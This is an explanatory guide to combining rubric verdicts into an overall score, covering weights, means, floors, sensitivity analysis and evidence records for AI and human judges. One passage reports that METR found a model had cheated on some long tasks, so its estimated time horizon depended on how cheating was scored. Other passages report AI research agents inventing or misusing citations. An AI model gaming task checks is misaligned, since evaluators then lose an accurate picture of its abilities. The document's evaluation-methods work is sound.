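The geometric mean also changes how many points each verdict adds to the total. Under the arithmetic mean, every clarity check passed adds 2 points. Under the geometric mean, a third pass for B would add 2.7 points, while A's fifth pass added only 1.4. The OECD handbook describes this as an incentive, since improving the weakest dimension raises the score most. The drawback is that a zero in any dimension makes the total zero. The briefing that got every claim correct but covered no required topics scores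 67 under the arithmetic mean and 0 under the geometric mean, and neither figure describes it well.

### How the weights decide the order

Equal weights can mean equal weight for each dimension or for each criterion, and here the choice changes the winner. If each dimension gets a quarter of the weight, A wins by 75 to 60. If each of the 65 criteria gets the same weight, B wins, because it passes 45 of them (69%) and A passes 42 (65%). Weighting the criteria equally gives accuracy almost half the total weight because it has 30 criteria. The OECD handbook warns about this effect, and adds that equal weights can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing weights.

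One expression decides which briefing leads under the arithmetic mean, whatever the weights. Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ be the weights of accuracy, source support, coverage and clarity, and put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

A − B = 0.4w₃ + 0.6w₄ − 0.2(w₁ + w₂)

Each number is the gap between the two briefings on that dimension. A is 0.4 ahead on coverage and 0.6 ahead on clarity, and 0.2 behind on each of the other two. Since the weights sum to 1, the right-hand side equals 0.6w₃ + 0.8w₄ − 0.2, so A leads whenever 3w₃ + 4w₄ is greater than 1. The stated weights give exactly 1, so the briefings tie. Moving a hundredth of the weight from accuracy to clarity would put A ahead by 0.8 points, and the reverse would put B ahead by the same amount. Anyone who is allowed to adjust the weights after seeing the scores can therefore choose the winner, which is another reason to freeze the weights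 along with the rubric.

### Compensatory masking and pass floors

A high average can hide a failure on the most important dimension. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calls this compensatory masking and proves that it can happen with any weighted arithmetic mean.

The proof applies to any weighted mean of at least two dimensions, with positive weights that sum to 1 and scores between 0 and 1. The critical dimension has weight w. The first item scores 0 on that dimension and 1 on all the others, so its total is 1 − w. The second item scores b on every dimension, so its total is b. For any b above 0 and below 1 − w, the first item has the higher total even though it scores lower on the critical dimension.

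With the briefings' weights, a briefing that gets every claim wrong but scores 100% on the other three dimensions has an overall rating of 60. A briefing that gets 17 of its 30 claims right and scores 60% on the other three dimensions ranks lower, at 58.7.

Giving the critical dimension more weight reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If that dimension has weight w, a gap of d on it, measured as a fraction of the full scale, lowers the overall rating by w × d. Higher scores on the other dimensions can raise the rating by at most 1 − w, so they can offset any gap smaller than (1 − w) ÷ w. They can offset a gap of any size when w is 0.4, and a gap of almost 25 points out of 100 when w is 0.8.

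The other formulas don't solve this problem either. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 72.1 for A and 57.9 for B, although A is less accurate. The minimum also ranks A higher, because B's lowest score is for clarity and the minimum treats all dimensions as equally critical.

A floor addresses the problem because high clarity cannot make up for a failed accuracy test. Lonkar argues that a composite score may rank systems that have passed the floors but should not decide whether they pass. Among those that pass, strength in one dimension can still mask weakness in another. A briefing with 70% accuracy may therefore outrank one with 95%, but the organisation has at least decided that 70% is good enough.

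That decision needs a justification, because a single disputed verdict could determine whether a briefing meets the floor. A briefing with 20 correct claims out of 30 fails, while one with 21 passes. Lonkar says the organisation should set its limits before anyone examines the results.

Sampling makes the floor harder to pass. If the briefing contains only these 30 claims, B's accuracy is 80%, apart from any wrong verdicts. If the claims are a random sample from a longer document, the true error rate could be higher than the raters' 20%. Lonkar therefore compares the allowed error rate with an upper confidence bound on the true rate. For 6 errors in 30, the one-sided 95% bound is about 36%, above the allowed 30%, so B would fail too. It would need at least 26 correct claims to pass.

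Even if the raters find no errors in n independent checks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 9.5% for 30 claims. To show that errors occur less than once in a thousand claims, the raters would need 2,995 checks without an error, and more if the claims are clustered, for example if many rest on the same table.

### A stated weight is not a dimension's influence

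*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows that a dimension's weight often differs from its share of what the score measures. Readers usually take a weight of 0.4 for accuracy to mean that accuracy makes up 40% of what the score measures, but a dimension can separate items in the ranking only if their scores on it differ. If every briefing had 80% accuracy, accuracy would have no effect on the order at any weight.

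They measure a dimension's influence as the share of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, if that dimension were held fixed. When the total rises linearly with the dimension, this share equals the squared correlation between the two.

In their example, a dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. Publication scores have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1, and none of the three are correlated. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variance in the total, and each of the others for 1/9. (The paper prints 1/63 for the other two, but its own formula for uncorrelated variables gives 1/9.)

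The dean could rescale all three dimensions to the same variance, but correlations between them would still distort the result. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, the squared correlations with the total are 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. Teaching then has nearly three times the influence of publications, even though their weights are equal.

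The same can happen with the briefings. Suppose that over several hundred briefings the standard deviation is 5 points for accuracy, 10 for source support, 25 for coverage and 20 for clarity, with no correlation between them. Multiplying each standard deviation by its weight and squaring the result gives contributions of 4, 9, 25 and 4 to the variance of the overall score. Coverage has a weight of only 0.2 but accounts for about 60% of that variance, while accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and accounts for less than 10%.

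Paruolo and colleagues found large mismatches between weights and actual influence in published indexes. In the 2009 Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for income per person, but fixing enrolment would have removed about 80% of the variance and fixing income 84%. These shares overlap because the indicators are strongly correlated, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its dimensions the same weight, yet fixing one would have removed about two thirds of the variance and fixing the other about a tenth. Its developers discussed the problem with Paruolo and colleagues, and the next version looked considerably better.

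Adjusting the weights does not always help. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each dimension its intended influence in five indexes that use arithmetic means. In four of them, at least one indicator needed a negative weight, so a country would have lost points for doing well on it.

The stated weights are still correct. They show how much a gain on one dimension offsets a loss on another in a single briefing, which is what its writer needs to know. Influence describes what separates the briefings in a particular collection, so it changes when the collection changes. Low influence can also be harmless, as when accuracy barely varies because every writer checks the figures carefully. An organisation that publishes a ranking should therefore give both the weight and the influence of each dimension.

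### What normalisation and ordinal scales do to a mean

The four dimensions of the briefings already share a scale, the percentage of criteria passed. Many composites combine quantities in different units, such as years and dollars, and first have to *normalise* them, or convert them to a common scale. The usual method, min–max, subtracts the lowest value in the set from each value and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest values.

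This can change the order even when the scores already share a scale. If the organisation applies min–max to A and B alone, the better briefing on each dimension gets 1 and the worse gets 0. B then scores 70 and A scores 30, so the tie becomes a 40-point lead. If the organisation then adds a weak third briefing, with 30 for accuracy, 20 for source support, 50 for coverage and 40 for clarity, B stays at 70 but A rises to 72 and takes the lead, even though no verdict on either briefing has changed.

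Standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, also depends on which items are in the set. A scale with fixed end points avoids this problem. On the percentage scale, 0 means that the item passed no criteria and 100 means that it passed all of them, whatever other items are in the ranking.

*Add or Multiply?*, a tutorial on choosing between options with several criteria, recommends multiplying scores because multiplication needs no normalisation. If the organisation doubles every accuracy score, each briefing's geometric mean grows by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. This holds only for changes of unit. Min–max normalisation also subtracts the minimum, which with only two briefings gives each a zero on some dimension and makes both geometric means 0.

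Ordinal scales also cause difficulty because they put levels in order but do not fix the distance between them. Suppose two dimensions use the five-level scale for source support, and one briefing gets levels 1 and 4 while another gets levels 2 and 3. Both average 2.5 if the levels are treated as equally spaced. If the organisation instead replaces each level with the middle of its percentage range (25, 62.5, 87.5 and 100 for levels 1 to 4), the first briefing averages 62.5 and the second 75, although the raters' judgements have not changed.

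Rules that use only the order of the levels avoid this. For example, the rule "at least level 3 on source support" gives the same result whatever numbers are assigned to the levels. Taking the lowest level across the dimensions also works, provided that each level is equally good on every dimension.

### Splitting a total that is not a sum

A tie between the two briefings is easy to explain under the arithmetic mean. Compared with A, B gains 8 points from accuracy and 6 from source support, and loses 8 from coverage and 6 from clarity. The geometric mean can't be broken down as simply, because the effect of each dimension depends on the scores for the others.

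*Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, can also divide the difference between A's and B's totals among the dimensions. The calculation replaces A's scores with B's, one dimension at a time, and records how much the total changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of replacement and averages the changes for each dimension.

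To keep the arithmetic short, we group accuracy and source support as "reliability", and coverage and clarity as "presentation". A's geometric mean is 64.8. Replacing A's reliability scores with B's raises it to 80.5, and then replacing the presentation scores lowers it to B's 65.3. If presentation is replaced first, the mean falls to 52.6, and replacing reliability then raises it to 65.3. Reliability therefore adds 15.6 points when replaced first and 12.7 when replaced second, an average of 14.2. Presentation subtracts an average of 13.7. The two averages sum to the half-point difference between the briefings.

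The scores on four separate dimensions can be switched from A's to B's in 24 orders. Under the minimum, B scores 10 points less than A, and the Shapley values are −12.5 for clarity, −2.5 for coverage, +4.2 for source support and +0.8 for accuracy. Accuracy is not the lowest score in either briefing, but it gets a little credit because in some orders source support rises to 70 first. A's accuracy of 60 is then the lowest score until B's 80 replaces it.

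For an arithmetic mean, every order gives the same answer, so the Shapley values are the weighted differences. For other rules, the values depend on the starting point, so comparing with an average briefing would give different numbers from comparing with A. The organisation should name the starting point whenever it publishes such a split. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of verdicts, so for all 65 the organisation would have to average over a random sample of orders.

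### Sensitivity analysis

If several rules and weights are defensible, the organisation can try them all and report how much the result changes. The OECD wrote its handbook with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and the procedure there covers choices at every stage of construction, from the selection of indicators to the final formula. For the briefings it could run as follows:

1. List each choice that could reasonably have gone another way, including which criteria to keep, how to treat missing or disputed verdicts, how to normalise, which weights to use and how to combine the dimensions.
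2. Write down the plausible alternatives for each choice, and the reason for considering them plausible.
3. Recalculate every briefing's score under each combination, or under several thousand random combinations if there are too many to run.
4. Report the range of scores and ranks for each briefing next to its published score.
5. Find out which choice causes most of the spread, by fixing one choice at a time and seeing how much the range narrows.

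The handbook calls the fourth step uncertainty analysis and the fifth sensitivity analysis, and notes that index builders do uncertainty analysis more often. Sensitivity analysis is worth the extra work because it shows the organisation which choice to defend or reconsider.

Across the rules in the table that produce a number, A scores between 50 and 75 and B between 40 and 67, and each briefing ranks first under at least one rule. A reader who sees these ranges will not treat the two 67s as precise measurements.

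The second step needs as much care as the calculations. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, A leads under the arithmetic mean about 80% of the time. But many of those sets give clarity more weight than accuracy, which nobody in the organisation wants. If the weights must keep the stated order of importance, from accuracy down to clarity, B leads about 82% of the time. An organisation could therefore support either briefing with an analysis that looks thorough, so a reviewer should ask why it considered only those weights.

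A stable ranking can still be a poor one. According to the handbook, robustness doesn't guarantee a sensible composite, and the main challenge is getting the underlying concept right. Every rule in the table would give the same answer if the organisation had left out an important dimension and the briefings happened to agree on the rest.

### Disclosing the rule

HELM Lite is a public ranking by Stanford researchers of 54 language models on ten tests. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, re-ranked the models by their mean score and then by their lowest score. The two rankings correlated at 0.89, but their top fives had no models in common, and one model moved by 21 places.

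Part of that difference probably comes from the tests' scales. The weakest result that Gilda and Gilda report for HELM Lite is 0.26, on a translation test that uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Good translations can score far below 1 on BLEU because a sentence can be translated correctly in many ways. The top models scored close to 1 on tests of school mathematics. Ranking by the minimum may therefore have mostly ranked models by their BLEU scores, which is a reason to check that the scales are comparable before using a minimum.

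Their proposal is still sound. They recommend disclosing the aggregation operator (the rule that combines the scores) and choosing it deliberately instead of using the arithmetic mean by default. They describe a family of rules that sort an item's scores from best to worst and attach weights to the positions. Putting all the weight on the worst score gives the minimum, and equal weights give the mean. A pessimism setting runs from 0 for the maximum to 1 for the minimum. Different sets of weights can share the same pessimism value, so a reviewer needs the weights themselves to audit a rating.

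Gilda and Gilda prefer the minimum score when failure on one dimension makes success on another worthless. For example, a false statement is still wrong even if it is coherent. When the dimensions are independent, such as performance in English and in Spanish, they allow strength in one to count alongside the other. They expect the objection that a minimum caps a model at its worst result even if it excels on nine of ten dimensions. They reply that they are asking for disclosure, with the minimum as the default only where safety is at stake.

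A rating rule needs a definition of success as well as a formula, and that definition can matter more than any weight. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The 50% time horizon is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

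In some attempts the model had cheated, and METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

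All three estimates come from the same evaluation, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does tasks in the intended way, while counting it as success measures how well the model gets credit by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts left several of the most informative long tasks without any data, which explains the very wide interval.

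METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Publishing them together was still much more useful than publishing only 11.3, because readers can see that the treatment of cheating determines the result.

### The case for publishing no total

In 1999 Jüni and colleagues tested what happens when different scales rate the same work. They used 25 quality scales to score 17 clinical trials that compared low-molecular-weight heparin with standard heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. With each scale, they separated high-quality from low-quality trials and compared the results of the two groups.

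With six scales, only the low-quality trials showed a significant advantage for low-molecular-weight heparin. With seven other scales, only the high-quality trials did. With the remaining 12, both groups gave similar results. A doctor who trusted only high-quality trials could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the drug depending on the scale.

The total scores had no significant association with the size of the treatment effect, but one individual component did. Trials whose outcome assessors knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average, with a wide confidence interval (1% to 57%). Jüni and colleagues concluded that reviewers should assess such components individually.

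This was one drug comparison with few trials, but later work on cancer treatment had a similar result. *Evaluating the role of quality assessment of primary studies in systematic reviews* used scales with published evidence of their reliability and validity. In a review on head and neck cancer, the number of comparisons that came from high-quality studies still ranged from 2 to 14, depending on the scale.

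Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, turned this into a rule. In version 5.2 of its handbook, it "emphatically discouraged" scales that produce a summary score. *The Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials* gives two of the reasons: such scales mix the quality of a trial's conduct with the quality of its write-up, and their weights are hard to justify.

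People who must choose will form an overall rating anyway. An official with time for one briefing has to decide whether A's coverage makes up for its errors. If the organisation publishes only the four dimension scores, the official will weigh them privately, perhaps differently from one day to the next, and no reviewer can check the result. Cochrane's *Summary assessments of the risk of bias* discourages adding up scores, but accepts that any overall assessment involves deciding which aspects matter most, and leaves that judgement to each review team.

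That reply justifies using an explicit rule, but the rule need not be a sum. Reviewers can agree that one serious flaw decides the outcome, and readers can check that rule as easily as a weighted mean. Jüni's results count most strongly against a total that hides its components and is presented as identifying good work for every purpose, and less strongly against one built for a single stated decision and shown with its components.

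For the two briefings, the organisation could first publish the four dimension scores, then whether each briefing met the accuracy floor, and then the overall score of 67 with its rule and range. An official looking for figures to quote would rule out A because it falls below the accuracy floor, without needing the overall score.

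## Tying each verdict to evidence and a source

Briefing A misses the accuracy floor because 12 of its 30 claims failed. Its writer may dispute some of those verdicts, and the organisation can answer only if the rater kept a record of what they read and why it settled the question. The 18 passes need records too, because a wrong pass changes the score as much as a wrong fail, and the writer has no reason to dispute a wrong pass.

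### The record of one verdict

Claim 12 cites the city's accounts, and this is the eighth of the briefing's 20 citations. The rater asked the three source-support questions in order, and the citation failed at the third. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and citation | Briefing A, claim 12, citation 8: "The bus programme cost 4.2 million in 2025" |
| Criterion | Source support, question 3: the passage states the claim, including its figure, unit and year, or lets the rater derive it by arithmetic alone |
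| Verdict | Fail |
| Quoted passage | "Bus programme, cost for the year: 2.4 million" |
| Location | Page 31, fourth line of the transport table |
| Source version | City accounts for 2025, first edition, downloaded on 3 March 2026, copy saved |
| Reason | The line covers the same programme and year but gives 2.4 million, and no arithmetic on the page turns that into 4.2 million |

Even when the mismatch looks obvious, writing down the reason commits the rater to the assumptions that this is the same programme, the same year and the whole cost. A reviewer who knows that the city lists fuel separately can then dispute the last assumption and accept the rest.

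A log of the judge's actions can't replace this field. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) makes the same point about AI research agents. The web standard W3C PROV can already represent documents, activities and whoever carried them out, but a reader also needs to know which source supports which claim, and how. For example, a log might show that the judge opened the accounts at 10:14, but not which of several hundred lines decided claim 12.

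Cochrane's 2011 tool for judging bias in clinical trials pairs every judgement of low, high or unclear risk with an entry called "support for judgement". Cochrane asks reviewers to quote the trial report where they can and to add their own comment separately. For example, a reviewer might quote a report's statement that patients were randomly allocated, then comment that the investigators probably did this properly because their earlier papers describe a sound method. Because the quotation and comment are separate, a second reviewer can accept the quotation but reject the inference. If the trial report gives no information, reviewers have to state that in the entry.

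The accuracy of claim 12 is a separate criterion and has its own record, apart from the one for citation 8. *CompareDR* (2026) is a benchmark for AI-written research reports. Its instructions let the judge use only the cited source when checking a citation, but any evidence when checking a fact. If another city document confirmed 4.2 million, claim 12 would pass for accuracy but citation 8 would still fail.

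### How RULERS ties scores to quotations

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a system that makes an AI judge produce similar records. The judge scores essays, summaries and other short texts, and quotes from the text it is scoring. These quotes can therefore show that an essay cites evidence, but not that the evidence is true.

Before scoring, RULERS uses a language model to turn the human-written rubric into a bundle of dimensions (which Hong and colleagues call traits), a 20-item checklist, descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence. It saves the bundle and computes its *hash*, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. It then uses the same bundle for every text in the task, so the judge can't reinterpret the rubric from one essay to the next.

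Locking the bundle preserves one reading of the rubric, which may not be the only reasonable one. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o build each bundle three times, the items almost always stayed within the original rubric, but the kind of evidence they required varied. For summaries, an average of 11.7 out of 20 items required a sentence-level quotation, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Someone should therefore read the bundle before locking it.

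To score an essay, RULERS numbers its sentences and paragraphs. The judge gives each checklist item a 0 if the quality is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present, and it cites evidence of the type that the bundle prescribes:

- For a specific feature, such as a claim or a grammar error, the judge quotes a sentence.
- For the development of an argument, it cites a paragraph.
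- For tone or overall flow, it writes a short diagnosis and adds supporting passages.
- For a quality that no short quotation can establish, it lowers its confidence or asks for human review.

Software then checks that each quotation appears word for word in the cited sentence. In one published example, a pupil urges readers to join a programme that shipped aid overseas after the Second World War. The judge gave a 2 for using relevant evidence and quoted sentence 14, in which a participant describes becoming more aware of other countries' needs. It gave a 1 for explaining how the evidence supports the pupil's position. The software can confirm that the quotation is in sentence 14, but a person has to decide whether it justifies a 2.

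The trait score comes from the average verdict. With *n* checklist items in a trait and verdicts *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, the formula is:

μ = (*d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ) ÷ 2*n*

Five items with verdicts of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 total 6 out of a possible 10, or 0.6. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. RULERS rounds the result when it isn't a whole number. The formula includes a verdict even if its quotation failed the software check, so a reviewer should look at the number of invalid quotations as well as the score.

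Finally, RULERS calibrates the result on 200 human-scored texts to correct for a judge that is stricter or more lenient than the human scorers. This step makes the score harder to audit. For the pupil's essay, the calibration used eight inputs: four trait scores, the essay's length, the judge's confidence, its uncertainty and a marker for ties. The regression also uses the squares and products of these inputs, for 44 terms in all, and a further step matches the results to the distribution of human scores. A reviewer can still recompute the final score with the fitted model, but can't tell how many points one verdict is worth without running it. Length also affects the score, although it isn't in the rubric.

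### What the quotations add

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a form of kappa that counts an error of two levels four times as heavily as an error of one. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with standard errors in brackets for the version without evidence:

| Dataset | What the judge scored | Full RULERS | Direct scoring, same calibration | RULERS without the evidence step |
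|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Pupils' argumentative essays | 0.708 | 0.541 | 0.683 (0.041) |
| SummHF | Summaries | 0.398 | 0.366 | 0.374 (0.026) |
| DREsS | Essays by learners of English | 0.529 | 0.345 | 0.509 (0.022) |
| WebNLG | Text generated from structured data | 0.614 | 0.561 | 0.561 (0.032) |

RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of the 16 combinations of four datasets and four judge models, though the other methods had no calibration in that comparison. The two exceptions were on SummHF with the Llama judges, where a checklist method called CheckEval had higher agreement (0.259 against 0.206 with the smaller model, and 0.461 against 0.445 with the larger). RULERS also needs enough human scores for calibration. With 100 calibration texts instead of 200, its agreement on SummHF was 0.339, compared with 0.374 for calibrated direct scoring.

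The large lead on the essays probably overstates the value of the checklist. The calibration used several inputs for RULERS, including length, but only one number for direct scoring. Longer school essays tend to get higher marks, so length alone could explain some of the lead. A fairer comparison would have given both methods the same extra inputs.

Removing the evidence step lowered agreement on every dataset, but the drops were small relative to the uncertainty. On ASAP 2.0, agreement fell by 0.025, and the standard error for the version without the step was 0.041. This is weak evidence that quotations make the judge more accurate. A better reason to include quotations is that they let someone else find the judge's mistakes, even if the quotations aren't what led the judge to its verdicts.

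All four judges date from 2024, and newer ones might gain more or less from having to quote. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested a related approach, giving the judge evidence instead of requesting it. It asked a model whether statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, matched the informal statements they were meant to express. The model was right 84.5% of the time on its own and 84.0% when its prompt included evidence from Lean. Letting that evidence overrule the model changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better.

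### Checking a text claim by claim

RULERS needs only the essay, but checking a briefing's accuracy requires outside documents. A checker has to split the briefing into claims, find sources for each one and judge whether those sources support it. Min and colleagues popularised this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which broke model-written biographies into small facts and checked them against Wikipedia. A year later, a system called SAFE used web searches instead.

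Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors. "The programme cost 4.2 million in 2025 and cut waiting times by a fifth" contains two claims, and a careless split drops the year from the second. To test *GANDR* (2026), a system for auditing AI-written legal answers, two law-trained annotators labelled 148 extracted claims without seeing the tool's verdicts. The tool flagged 87.5% of the claims the annotators questioned, and they agreed with about 80% of its flags. But the annotators saw only claims the tool had extracted, so the test couldn't reveal any it had dropped.

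The judging step is also far from solved. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their own company's checker on 29,320 claims, each supplied with the document to check it against. The checker asks models from different providers typed questions about each part of a claim, stores every answer, and combines the answers by a fixed rule. It counts a contradiction only when two models agree. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was 79.5%. The best previously published system scored the same after rounding, and random guessing would score 50%.

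Two of the models that Hobbs and Hinson used accepted about 89% of supported claims when they worked alone, but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. A judge with those rates would probably pass about 16 of Briefing A's 18 sound claims and 4 of its 12 faulty ones. The accuracy score would then be 67% instead of 60%, and the overall score about 70 instead of 67. Six of the 30 verdicts would be wrong, but the overall score would change by less than three points because the errors partly cancel out.

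As with RULERS, the stored evidence seems to help reviewers check verdicts more than it improves accuracy. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the full system scored only 0.37 points higher than its strictest model alone, well within the margin of error. But with the full system, a reviewer can see which answers led to a verdict, whereas the single model returns only a probability.

A text can also pass every claim check and still omit half of what it should cover. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called DeCE. A model turns the requirements in an expert's reference answer into criteria, then scores precision (whether the content is accurate and relevant) separately from recall (whether it covers the required concepts). On legal questions, DeCE's scores correlated with expert judgements at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a model that gave one overall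 score. Experts had to revise about 12% of the generated criteria. The method needs a good reference answer, which few organisations have for a new policy briefing.

When several AI agents write a report together, a reviewer may also want to know which of them introduced an error. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and Wang (2026) test each agent's output against the material that agent received. Almost every kind of agent made many mistakes, except those that summarised a single document. The agent that coordinated the others made mostly citation errors, for example by passing on a finding without its source.

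### Four ways the evidence can fail

Sometimes the quotation or its source does not exist. *ReportBench* (2025) gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that counted bus passengers from video frames and cited a web address that appears to be invented. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, estimated that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited by ten AI systems had never existed. Most of those systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer results suggest that AI systems now invent sources less often. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), experts found no invented references from ChatGPT Deep Research, although only 78% of its references were free of errors.

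Software catches most invented quotations by requiring an exact match with the source. *VERDI* (2026), a method for estimating how far to trust a judge, accepts a quotation if at least 80% of its words overlap with the source. This allows for harmless formatting differences, but it can also let a wrong number through. If a quotation changes 2.4 to 4.2 in "The bus programme cost 2.4 million in 2025", seven of the eight words still match, or 87.5%, counting numbers as words. Even when the quoted words match exactly, an ellipsis can hide the removal of a "not". A checker should therefore ignore spacing and capitals, require every number to match, and show the reader the words that an ellipsis removed.

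*The quotation exists but does not support the verdict.* Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured the gap between these two conditions. They gave 14 models 222 medical questions and the relevant sections of clinical guidelines, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked the wording, and an AI judge decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim. Some of the results were:

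| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that their quotations fully support | After searching the same sections for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 5's shortfall comes from details missing from its quotations. In one case it recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quotation included only the aspirin recommendation, not the week. The last column suggests that most such details were in the material the model had read, but that doesn't help a reader who sees only the quotation. The AI judge agreed well with two human annotators (kappas of 0.81 and 0.86), though the sample had only 70 cases and both annotators co-wrote the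 study.

Audits of AI research reports also find far more unsupported claims than dead links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that over 94% of the links from the strongest models worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims matched the pages' content. Factual accuracy fell by about 42% on average as two of the models increased their searching from 2 tool calls to 150. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and Laban, 2025) put citation accuracy between 40% and 80%.

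These percentages depend heavily on how an audit treats partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open biomedical questions for AI agents, examined 4,649 citations to real papers. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. An audit could report an error rate of 16% or 63% from the same verdicts. The organisation avoids this ambiguity for its briefings because partial support fails its third question.

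*The quotation is selective.* Suppose a footnote under the line for the bus programme states that the 2.4 million leaves out 1.8 million for fuel. The rater's quotation would be genuine and would appear to justify the fail, but the full cost would be 4.2 million, as the briefing claimed. The three-sentence summary in a source often omits this kind of qualification, so the reviewer has to read the surrounding text as well as check the quotation against the document.

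AI judges are prone to this error even when they see evidence for both sides. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judges 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer "conflicting", and the prompt explained when to do so, but they chose one side on 21% to 48% of the claims. When Xu asked two of them separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, they identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the result suggests adding a field to the verdict record for the strongest passage against the verdict. The rater would fill it in before giving the verdict, or write that they looked and found none.

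*The source is wrong.* If the city's accountant swapped two digits, the verdict on claim 12's accuracy is false even though the quotation, its location and the reasoning are all correct. To find this error, the rater has to compare the accounts with another source, such as the contract with the bus company.

### Source quality and circular citation

A rater can't cross-check every source, so the organisation needs rules about which kinds to trust for which claims. Audited accounts are a good source for what a transport programme cost, but they don't show whether passengers like it. A city press release isn't much better for judging popularity, because the city wants the programme to look popular. The rules should consider how the source's author knows the fact and what they gain if readers believe it, which a single ranking of sources from best to worst would miss. The organisation should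 put these rules in the rubric, because a rater who chooses them during scoring can always find a reason to dismiss an inconvenient source.

Several sources that agree may all depend on one. Suppose a newspaper, a research institute and an online encyclopedia all put the cost at 4.2 million. If the newspaper took the figure from a draft of Briefing A and the others copied the newspaper, the briefing is indirectly citing itself. To detect this, the rater traces each source's references back to whoever measured or recorded the figure, and writes that origin in the verdict record.

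Whether sources are independent can greatly affect a verdict. Suppose the rater initially thinks claim 12 is as likely to be true as false, and each source is three times as likely to report 4.2 million if the figure is right as if it is wrong. Three independent sources raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If all three copied one report, the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%. If that report copied the briefing, the probability stays at 50%. Hobbs and Hinson's checker applies part of this reasoning by counting evidence with a shared origin only once, but their benchmark supplied one document per claim, so it couldn't test this rule.

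### How to evidence an absence

A rater who fails a briefing for leaving out a topic has no passage to quote as evidence. *GANDR*, which covers legal auditing, lists such cases among its unsolved problems. In RULERS, a verdict of 0 means the judge found nothing, and a reviewer can't tell from the empty evidence field whether the judge searched carefully.

The record can describe the search instead. Suppose Briefing B omits fares, one of the ten required topics. The rater would record:

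- what they searched, such as the whole briefing including tables and footnotes, in a fixed version
- how they searched, such as reading it in full and then looking for "fare", "ticket", "price" and "pass"
- the nearest passage they found, perhaps a sentence on page 9 about falling revenue
- why that passage falls short, which is that it never mentions what passengers pay

A reviewer can overturn this verdict with a single passage about fares. If the reviewer searches and finds none, the verdict becomes more credible, depending on how good the search was. The organisation can measure search quality by inserting short passages on missing topics into copies of its briefings. A judge that finds 18 of 20 inserted passages misses about one in ten, so it will sometimes report that a topic is missing when the briefing covers it.

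Absences outside the briefing are harder to verify. Nobody can search every city to confirm a claim like "No other city has tried this". The rater can list the databases, languages and dates they covered and report finding no counterexample, which is weaker than confirming the claim. The organisation should decide in advance how to score such cases and give AI judges a "not enough evidence" option. Even that won't fully solve the problem, because Xu's judges chose a side about as often when evidence was missing as when it conflicted.

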